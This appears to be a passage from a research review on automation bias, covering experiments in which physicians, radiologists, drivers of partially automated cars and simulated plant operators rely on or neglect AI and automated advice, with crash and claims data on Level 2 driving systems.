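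Part of the difficulty is that following the labels produces evidence that seems to confirm them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. The second group would have about five fewer recoveries only because fewer of its patients received the drug. To discover that the labels were meaningless, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups and ignore the more obvious difference in total recoveries.

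In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. A doctor who treats most patients and sees most of them recover can easily credit the drug. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who treated more patients also tended to rate the drug as more effective.

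These results do not establish that doctors are this credulous at work. Vinas and colleagues recruited the participants online and took their word that they were physicians. The participants knew nothing about the invented disease and had not been told whether the AI had been validated, so deferring to it may have been reasonable at first. The effect may also have little to do with AI, since the same researchers had earlier found it among members of the public without presenting the labels as coming from an AI.

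### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Language models can give a doctor a complete diagnosis with reasons, and a wrong diagnosis can be written as fluently as a correct one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested the effect of deliberately wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

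Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Physicians could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

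Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These averages include the three cases in which the researchers did not alter the advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, scores on the altered cases were about 28 points lower with flawed advice. On the same assumption, physicians given wrong advice still named the right diagnosis in more than half of the altered cases.

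The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice and had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without a language model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials that compared doctors working with and without AI, using unaltered advice. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Wrong advice can therefore do harm even when access to the model helps on average.

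### Correct answers gained and lost

An experiment can measure this balance by recording a doctor's answer before and after the doctor sees the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did so with 46 physicians in dermatology and a language model that cited medical sources. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answer and could change theirs. The wrong answers they saw were errors the model actually made. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

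The model was wrong on 48 occasions when the physician had started with the right answer. The physicians kept their own answer on 31 of these. When they thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own on only 8 of 23 occasions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The citations may not have caused the difference, because a physician already leaning toward the model's answer may have judged its sources more generously.

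Counting the correct answers people abandon after wrong advice can exaggerate its harm, because people also change correct answers when the AI agrees with them. Two other studies allow a similar comparison. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI recommendation. After seeing it, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI.

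| Study | Decisions with AI | Correct answers lost | Lost by adopting an AI error or after wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 23 | 17 |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | 1,300 | 46 | 13 |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 5,264 | 32 | 12 |

In the ear study, most of the correct diagnoses that participants changed to wrong ones had originally matched the AI's. Doubt, fatigue or a slip might explain these changes, and counting them as automation bias would overstate that bias several times over.

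The 7% rate that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts excludes changes of that kind and is close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But some experts would probably have answered differently after two weeks even without advice.

The experts judged half of the images under time pressure. Hurrying did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Overall, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. That may be sensible, since Rosbach and colleagues note that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. They add that people usually move only about 30% of the way toward such advice.

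### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

The largest experiment on how doctors weigh AI advice found that they paid too little attention to it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The predictions were the AI's real output, given as the probability of each disease. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

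The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18% when they saw the predictions, so they did take them into account. Their readings improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

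To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined two pieces of evidence. It works with odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if they did not. For someone who combined the evidence correctly, b and d would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own view. Agarwal and colleagues call giving the AI's evidence too little weight automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found automation neglect.

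Giving good advice too little weight loses some of its benefit but should not make anyone worse off. The harm arose because the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as entirely new evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray and so overlapped with their own opinion. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI puts the probability of disease at 30%. The radiologist may take this as independent evidence of disease and become more worried. But the AI has probably responded to the same shadow, and if a real abnormality would usually have scored higher, 30% is a reason to worry less. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where a correct calculation would have lowered them.

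These results differ from those of the experiments in which wrong advice misled doctors, largely because the researchers measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether radiologists gave the AI the right weight across all cases, while Taib and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. A person can give an aid too little weight overall and still be misled whenever it fails.

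Suppose a radiologist working alone puts the probability of disease at 60%, and the AI's prediction is evidence that should divide the odds by nine. If the two opinions were independent, the correct combined probability would be 14%. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist adjusts too little and arrives at 45%. But if the patient does have the disease, and the radiologist orders further tests only above 50%, the AI's prediction has still turned a correct decision into a wrong one. A radiologist who weighed the evidence perfectly would also decide against further tests, and with more confidence, because their estimate would be 14%.

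An error on a case where the AI is wrong therefore doesn't prove over-reliance by itself. A researcher must also know how reliable the AI normally is in such cases and how much weight it deserved. The mammography experiment shows that readers can miss cancers because the AI flags nothing, but it doesn't show that they were irrational to be reassured, since in ordinary screening the AI is nearly always right when it flags nothing.

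The definitions do not explain everything. The chest X-ray radiologists had to give a probability for each disease, so they had to form an opinion even when the AI's number was low. A mammography reader must first find the tumour. If readers spend less time searching when the AI flags nothing, they may have no evidence of their own to weigh against its result. Agarwal and colleagues had also shown their participants 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, while the mammography readers had limited experience with AI.

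### Frequent errors and no patient at stake

Researchers need many examples of wrong advice to study how people respond to it. The mammography tool was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, the altered language model was wrong on three of six, and the labels on the fictitious patients gave physicians no useful information. By contrast, the AI in the lung pathology trial was wrong in 120 of 5,264 decisions, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120, pathologists gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which amounts to about one in 440 of all decisions.

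Frequent AI errors can bias the results in either direction. Participants who notice several mistakes may become more suspicious than they would at work, and the experiments then understate the problem. A test set with many cancers also keeps readers alert. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns against using error-correction rates from such sets as estimates for a screening programme, although comparisons between conditions within the experiment remain valid. It is therefore quite uncertain whether the 61% miss rate would apply in a clinic where the AI seldom fails.

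The errors may also be unrealistic. A researcher can insert a mistake into an easy case, but a real model tends to fail on cases that are difficult for people too. Doctors might catch an inserted mistake because the case is easy, or accept one that a working model would rarely make. The experiments with Chanda and colleagues' language model and the mammography tool avoid this problem by using mistakes the models actually made, though the mammography researchers chose how many to include.

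No patient is harmed if a participant in these experiments is careless, so some doctors may search less thoroughly than they would in practice. Others may recall more women because no one will undergo an unnecessary biopsy as a result. Real cases often come with earlier scans, a colleague's opinion and the chance to order another test, any of which might expose a mistake. Real work also brings interruptions and long shifts, which could make checking worse.

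Most of these experiments ended after a few sessions, before participants could develop habits. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) found in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* that radiologists at one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the lung clots that an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. That change could reflect growing over-reliance or a justified increase in trust. Trials in real screening can follow doctors for longer and count the cancers they find, but if the AI rarely misses a cancer, researchers have few chances to see what doctors do when it does.

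## Experiments with drivers, plant operators and security screeners

On a test track, researchers can choose when the automation will fail and what will be in the road when it does, whereas in a clinical trial they have to wait for the AI to miss something. They can also compare failures with and without a warning, which matters because a Level 2 car is not guaranteed to give one.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

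Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, reported three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise. Reminders during the drive had also kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act. The drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

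The mammography readers may not have looked at the tumours they missed, but these drivers were looking at the obstacle, so a failure of search cannot explain their crashes. A camera that checked only where the drivers were looking would have rated them as attentive.

The 28% comes from 76 drivers, so the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Some participants may also have assumed they would be kept safe on a test track, which would make them slower to intervene than on a motorway.

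### Failures with and without a warning

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes two test-track experiments that used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a machine that the participant believes is automatic. In one experiment, drivers supervised an assisted-driving system and then met a hazard without warning. A third responded late or not at all, and crashed.

In the other experiment, the automation was fully responsible for the driving, so the driver did not have to watch the road. Shortly before the hazard came into view, the car issued a take-over request, a signal to resume control. Every driver did so and avoided the hazard. They also performed much as they did after manual driving, whether the automation had been on for a short time or for as long as about 15 minutes.

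The difference in crashes can't be attributed to the warning alone, because the experiments also used different kinds of automation and gave drivers different duties. The request to take over came before the hazard was visible, so drivers were already back in control when they had to deal with it. The result shows that people can take over well when they have notice, but not that a last-moment alarm would have prevented the crashes in the first experiment.

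Pipkorn suggests that this timing probably explains why earlier simulator studies found worse driving after a take-over. A car can give early notice only if it detects the problem early. Pipkorn describes a draft United Nations regulation for low-speed unsupervised systems that required the car to wait at least 10 seconds after a take-over request before starting its own emergency manoeuvre. The rule therefore relied on the car detecting the problem more than 10 seconds ahead. A Level 2 car cannot warn the driver about a stopped lorry it has not recognised.

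Victor and several co-authors worked at Volvo Cars, which also helped collect Pipkorn's data, and both studies used the same kind of unwarned hazard. The two crash rates should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### Whether hands on the wheel help

In Pipkorn's first experiment, some drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and others did not. Both groups crashed equally often and responded similarly. By contrast, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better...?*, found that hands-on drivers steered sooner when Level 2 automation stopped working without any alert, after 3.7 seconds on average compared with 8.5 seconds for hands-off drivers. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

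The kind of failure probably accounts for the difference. In the experiment by Hussain and colleagues, the car drifted, and a driver holding the wheel may feel that the steering has changed. In Pipkorn's experiment, the automation appeared to be working normally as the car approached an obstacle, and the driver could not tell from the wheel that the car would not swerve. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel may therefore protect them against loss of steering but do little about an obstacle the automation has not detected. The difference of 4.8 seconds is large, since a car travelling at the speed of the Ford in the NTSB's report would cover about 160 metres in that time.

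### Seeing a hazard and waiting to act

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to separate noticing a hazard from responding to it. Forty-eight experienced drivers each completed four urban drives of about nine minutes at 30 mph, manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation, by day and after dark. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn. In half of these events, the hazard then moved into the driver's path.

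Eye-tracking glasses showed no significant difference in how soon drivers looked at the real hazards with and without automation. But drivers using automation acted later in all three types of event.

| Hazard | First action, manual driving | First action, Level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
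| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

The times are relative to when the potential hazard became real. At 30 mph, a car travels about 9 to 14 metres during the delays. Manual drivers often responded before a pedestrian stepped out, and they were also more likely to respond to pedestrians who stayed on the pavement. Drivers using automation tended to wait until the danger was real.

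Two features of the method may exaggerate the delay. Lee and colleagues told participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, and touching the brake turned it off, so a driver following instructions had a reason not to slow down as a precaution. They also counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a response, which someone steering manually might make during normal driving but a driver with both hands off the wheel would not.

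More importantly, the drivers knew that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving up physical control of the car, not the effect of trusting a system that has braked correctly hundreds of times. If drivers react later even when they know the car will not help them, drivers with good reason to expect help might react later still.

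Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator where the car sometimes failed to detect a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no take-over request. Some drivers saw boxes on the windscreen around everything the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some neither. When the car missed a hazard, the display showed no box around it or drew a path that ran into it, so an attentive driver could see the mistake.

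Showing what the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and better awareness was associated with better take-overs. Showing the planned path increased trust the most, which may not be an advantage when that path would hit a pedestrian. The four display conditions had only about a dozen drivers each, if the groups were equal. Even so, the experiment points to a real difficulty in Level 2 driving, which is that drivers who see a hazard usually cannot tell whether the car has detected it.

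### Paper, screen and AI guidance in a simulated plant

Besides raising an alarm, AI in a control room can identify the likely fault and show the operator which valve to adjust and by how much. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of guidance with ordinary written procedures. The 92 volunteers, whose average age was 25, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering in Turin, with some doctoral students, professors and others.

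After 30 to 45 minutes of training, participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. They handled three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a temperature control failed, and the operator had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while other alarms sounded. Each participant was in one of four groups.

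| Group | Alarms | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | Paper procedures |
| 2 | Ranked by colour | Paper procedures |
| 3 | Ranked by colour | Procedures on screen |
| 4 | Ranked by colour | Procedures on screen and AI suggestions |

The AI group rated its procedures about as helpful as group 3 did, and all four groups gave their lowest ratings for the third and hardest fault. Ranking the alarms made a clearer difference to participants' opinions, as group 1 consistently felt less able to tell which alarms mattered. These ratings don't show which group ran the plant better.

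*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared the performance of 47 participants with and without AI suggestions, apparently drawn from groups 3 and 4. Those with AI reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster, triggered fewer alarms and kept closer to the action experts had prescribed. They also reported a lighter workload. Yet the final consequences, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

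The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. This looks like the loss of an up-to-date picture that Bainbridge described in 1983, but differences in the questions could partly explain the lower score. During each fault, experimenters asked participants questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5. They asked the groups without AI which alarm needed checking first, and why. The list for the AI group instead had questions about what the AI's suggestion concerned and whether it was clear. Participants also rated their own awareness lower with AI, though people may not know what they have failed to notice.

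*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 41 participants, those with AI had significantly smaller pupils, which suggests lower mental load. Differences in heart rate, skin temperature and sweating were not significant. Abbas and colleagues mention that smaller pupils could mean operators were less burdened or less engaged.

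### Why correct advice cannot reveal over-reliance

Abbas and colleagues warn that operators may come to rely too heavily on the AI. Their experiment cannot show whether this happens, because the researchers treated the AI's suggestions as the best available action throughout. Gaze maps showed that the AI group concentrated on the suggestions and the controls they needed to adjust. These participants also opened fewer of the detailed plant diagrams. This behaviour is efficient if the advice is always right, but it would be dangerous if the AI named the wrong valve, a situation participants never faced.

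The design also affects how to interpret differences between individuals. Participants who departed further from the AI's recommended settings took longer to recover the plant, as one would expect when the recommendation is correct. This gives no reason to think that following the AI is a good policy in general. If the researchers had included one more fault, for which the AI confidently identified the wrong cause, they could have counted how many people in group 4 followed it and compared their performance with group 3's.

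Most of the mistakes that the researchers recorded suggest that participants used the AI too little rather than too much. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants did not immediately notice an AI suggestion, and some skipped crucial steps while following one. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when they were short of time. People who tried to follow both sometimes thought that the two conflicted, became confused and gave up on the AI.

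That last reaction is worrying because a plant manager might expect written procedures to serve as a check on the AI. Comparing the two takes time and attention, and these participants often had too little of either. They were also new to the plant, and an experienced operator might have recognised that two differently worded instructions meant the same thing. Amazu and colleagues observed these errors but give no rates, so it is unclear which was the most common.

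Some errors were unrelated to trust in AI. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. During the third fault, the supervisor told operators to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms.

### How much of the task to automate

The Turin participants had to carry out the AI's suggestions themselves. Other control-room experiments have varied how much the automation does. In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), operators performed a simulated steam-generator task under several degrees of automation. A design that the researchers call consensual operation and one with high automation gave the best combined results.

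The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission obtained less consistent results in two studies of simulated reactor emergencies. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) compared management by consent, in which the automation acts only if the operator approves, with management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects. Management by exception, which gives the automation more of the job, sometimes produced faster responses but did not reliably reduce workload. On some simpler tasks it also made participants feel more rushed, possibly because they had to object before the automation acted.

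Neither set of findings provides much evidence about the effects of wrong advice. The abstract by Yang and colleagues reports no trials in which the automation erred, and the main conclusions of Watkins and colleagues concern workload, speed and trust. Watkins and colleagues also measured how much participants depended on the automation, but dependence is over-reliance only if the automation is not reliable enough to justify it. In the earlier experiments on degrees of automation, the more automation there was, the worse people generally performed once it stopped working, so the design that performs best in a test without failures could perform worst when the automation fails.

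### Baggage screeners and people watching cameras

None of these experiments involved security screeners, whose work is more like reading a mammogram than driving. A screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag, in which software may have framed something suspicious, and either clears the bag within seconds or sends it for a hand search. The mammography results suggest that screeners would miss more of the threats that the software leaves unmarked, but measuring how many more would require an experiment with screeners.

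The problem could be worse at an airport because a smuggler, unlike a tumour, can adapt to the software by learning which items it fails to mark and carrying only those. The smuggler's chance of getting an item through then depends on how often screeners miss threats the software has not marked, not on the software's average miss rate. If screeners behaved like the mammography readers, relying on the software would roughly double that chance, even if it detected 90% of the threats in an official test.

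False alarms would probably affect screeners differently from radiologists. A hand search shows within minutes that a bag was harmless, whereas a missed weapon leaves the checkpoint unnoticed. Screeners therefore get prompt evidence that alerts are often wrong, but almost no evidence that the software has missed a threat. This might teach them to dismiss the frames, but Meyer's experiment suggests that a frame drawn on the X-ray image itself would be hard to ignore. A useful experiment would show the same screeners the same bags with and without the software, and report results for unmarked threats and falsely marked bags separately.

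A security guard can't watch every camera feed. If the software shows the guard only the clips it flags, the guard will miss everything it doesn't flag. In the mammography example, an aid used this way did harm once it missed more than about one cancer in six, but the radiologist performed fairly well alone. Suppose a guard would miss 80% of intruders without help and dismisses 5% of correct alerts. The software would then be better than nothing unless it missed more than about 79% of intruders. Even heavy reliance on a mediocre aid can be an improvement when people perform badly without it.

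### Time, rarity and the chance to check

The tasks also differ in how easily a person can find out that the AI is wrong.

| Person | Time to act | Real events | Checking an alert or suggestion | Checking when the AI is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Seconds | Rare on any one trip | Look at the road | Look at the road, usually without knowing what the car has detected |
| Plant operator | Often minutes, sometimes seconds | Rare | Compare it with instruments and procedures | Keep watching the readings |
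| Baggage screener | Seconds for an image, minutes for a search | Very rare, apart from inserted test images | Search the bag | Examine the whole image |
| Camera guard | Often minutes | Rare | Watch the clip | Watch the unflagged footage, which is seldom practical |

Drivers have the least time but the most direct evidence, because the hazard is in front of them. They can also override the car with little harm. A driver who slows gently for a bag that the car would have avoided loses a few seconds, provided that nobody is following too closely. A plant operator who overrides correct advice may shut down production or make the fault worse, so it is reasonable to want stronger evidence first. That evidence is spread over several screens and may take minutes to gather.

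As in the medical experiments, problems occurred far more often than they do in practice, which probably kept participants alert. Drivers in Lee and colleagues' experiment met 24 hazardous or potentially hazardous events in about 36 minutes. Victor and colleagues came closer to real driving by staging a conflict after half an hour of reliable automation, but most drivers would meet one much less often than that. Real drivers and operators may therefore react more slowly than the participants did.

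Inexperience could bias the results in either direction. A chemical engineering student with less than an hour's training has little knowledge to help them challenge an AI's diagnosis, while a veteran might spot an error at once. But the student also hasn't seen the system work before, and so has less reason to trust it. In the Turin experiment, participants who knew more about the industry tended to prefer the written procedures. However, they were a small group of students and recent graduates who rated their own familiarity, so the result is weak evidence about operators with 20 years in one plant.

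People in simulators face no real danger, and short sessions give them little time to get bored. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. Overall they did about as well with Level 2 automation as without it, but over 40 minutes their ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined more with the automation on. That decline would barely have shown up in a nine-minute drive, and even 40 minutes is far shorter than a night shift in a control room or a year of commuting in the same car.

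## How drivers behave and crash when partial automation is on

Drivers' habits take longer to form than a simulator session lasts. To study how they develop, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers a car for four weeks. The volunteers were asked to drive it as they would their own and were filmed.

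### A month in a borrowed car

In the first trial, ten people drove a 2017 Volvo S90, whose Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that signs of disengagement more than doubled over the month, and that drivers became over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. The researchers later found that they had miscoded some of the video, recoded all the Volvo footage, and raised the figures to more than 3 times and 17 times.

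Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers from the Boston area. Software read the icons on the instrument panel to tell whether the automation was on. Trained analysts coded the video second by second, noting when the driver held a phone, touched the car's screen, ate, groomed or had both hands off the wheel. The researchers kept only motorway driving above 25 mph and discarded video too dark to code. That left about 139 hours, with little night driving.

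The table shows the percentage of driving time each group spent on activities that require the eyes and a hand, such as using a phone or eating.

| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 2.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 3.0 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
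| C (9 drivers) | 25.9 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. Drivers in group C spent about a third of their time using Pilot Assist on other activities from the start.

Group A, the drivers from the first trial, had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the next two. Group B drivers almost never let go of the wheel and used electronics less as the month went on, but the share of time they spent eating, grooming and the like rose from 1% to 24%.

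Volvo had updated the software twice between groups, first to keep the automated steering active in more places and then to make the warning to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers had also changed how they recruited and trained group C. Its members drove at least 100 motorway miles a week, and their training stressed the benefits of the automation, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the researchers suggest that people may relax sooner if they drive a lot on roads where the system works well. If so, group C is the best guide to ordinary use, because such drivers account for most of the miles with automation on. Group C alone supplied 82% of the hours with Pilot Assist.

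The 17-fold figure is based on very little driving. Group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in the second fortnight, so 6.2% of that time is less than four minutes, spread over roughly 20 episodes. The true increase over manual driving could plausibly be anywhere from about 3-fold to 88-fold. Chance could explain group A's threefold rise in other activities, and group C's excess over manual driving in the second fortnight, though not in the first. Together, the three groups provide convincing evidence that these drivers paid less attention with Pilot Assist on, but only a rough estimate of how much less.

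IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a similar trial in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered an attention warning about every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26% while that of escalated warnings fell by 64%, as drivers learned how soon they had to respond. They also looked away and let go of the wheel more often in the seconds around each warning.

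### Drivers choose when to switch it on

Studies of everyday driving mostly agree with the trials. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) analysed four sets of recordings and found that drivers did other tasks more often, and for more of the time, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off.

That difference may exaggerate the effect of the automation. On a clear, straight motorway, a driver is more likely both to switch on the automation and to pick up a phone. In research by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), drivers who had Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks used the automation more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was demanding. Following the same people over time avoids part of this problem. As these drivers gained experience, they triggered more warnings and became more likely to do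 things other than drive.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) compared two sets of recordings. In the first, drivers had 50% higher odds of doing something besides driving when they used automated speed control and lane keeping together, and 80% higher odds of doing a task that needed their eyes or hands. Drivers in the second set were instead more distracted when driving manually, possibly because they did not trust the automation. Volvo groups A and B showed the same caution at first, then relaxed.

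Cooper and colleagues (2023) found that partial automation did not by itself increase fatigue. Drivers tended to use it when the driving was easy and they were already at risk of becoming tired. Reagan and colleagues cite road tests in which supervising the automation took more mental effort than driving manually, even after six weeks of practice, though the effort had fallen on simple stretches of motorway. Some drivers seem to work hard at supervising, while others use their spare attention for something else.

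A much larger study should help to explain these differences. The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to analyse recordings of more than 230 drivers over periods of up to 18 months, but reports no findings. The researchers will check whether people switch on Level 2 because they are getting sleepy or want to use a phone. If they do, some of the distraction would have happened anyway, and the automation might make it less dangerous.

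### What owners believe their cars can do

IIHS surveyed regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. Users said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unaided, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*. The survey paper, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023), warns that nobody can do this safely.

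National surveys suggest that trust is growing. In the AAA Foundation's report on attitudes from 2019 to 2025, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that drivers came to see more assistive technology as safer and had fewer concerns about it.

Drivers get regular reminders that the systems are fallible, at least in heavy traffic. The AAA Mountain West Group (2025) reports that engineers testing five cars on the road recorded a situation the system failed to handle every 3.2 miles, or about every nine minutes. Most involved another car cutting in or poor lane centring. A driver can easily see and correct these failures, and after dozens of them may feel like a competent supervisor, even though correcting a drift gives no practice at noticing that the car has not detected a stopped lorry.

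### Comparing cars with and without the system

Partial automation might prevent more crashes than the added distraction causes. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), looked for the net effect in records for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and for BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. The manufacturers told them which cars had which features, so they could compare cars that had partial automation with cars that had only crash-avoidance features, which intervene in an emergency. This comparison matters because the two kinds of feature usually come together, and automatic emergency braking alone roughly halves rear-end crashes.

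In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction (IIHS, 2024). It brought none in the BMW and Mini cars either. But claims data do not show the type of road and include many low-speed bumps, so a benefit on motorways could fail to show up in the total.

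*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used police reports from 17 states and counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle in front or unintentionally left its lane. On motorways, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes per mile than Rogues with only the crash-avoidance features. Both differences were of borderline statistical significance.

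Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and its steering works only behind another vehicle. There, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer rear-end crashes and 31% fewer lane-departure crashes. If the automation had caused the reduction on motorways, the reduction should have been smaller on these roads, but it was larger.

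Other differences between the cars or their owners probably explain much of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark. People who pay for the system may also drive more carefully. For the BMW and Mini cars, the lane-departure rate was 11% lower with partial automation, but that could easily be due to chance. Cicchino did not compare their rear-end crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking.

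Nobody knew whether the system was on at the time of a crash, which is a serious weakness in these studies. If drivers used the system for a tenth of their motorway miles and it halved their crash rate while on, their overall motorway crash rate would fall by only 5%. If it doubled their crash rate while on, the overall rate would rise by 10%. The BMW result is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase, so it could reflect either a very good system or a dangerous one.

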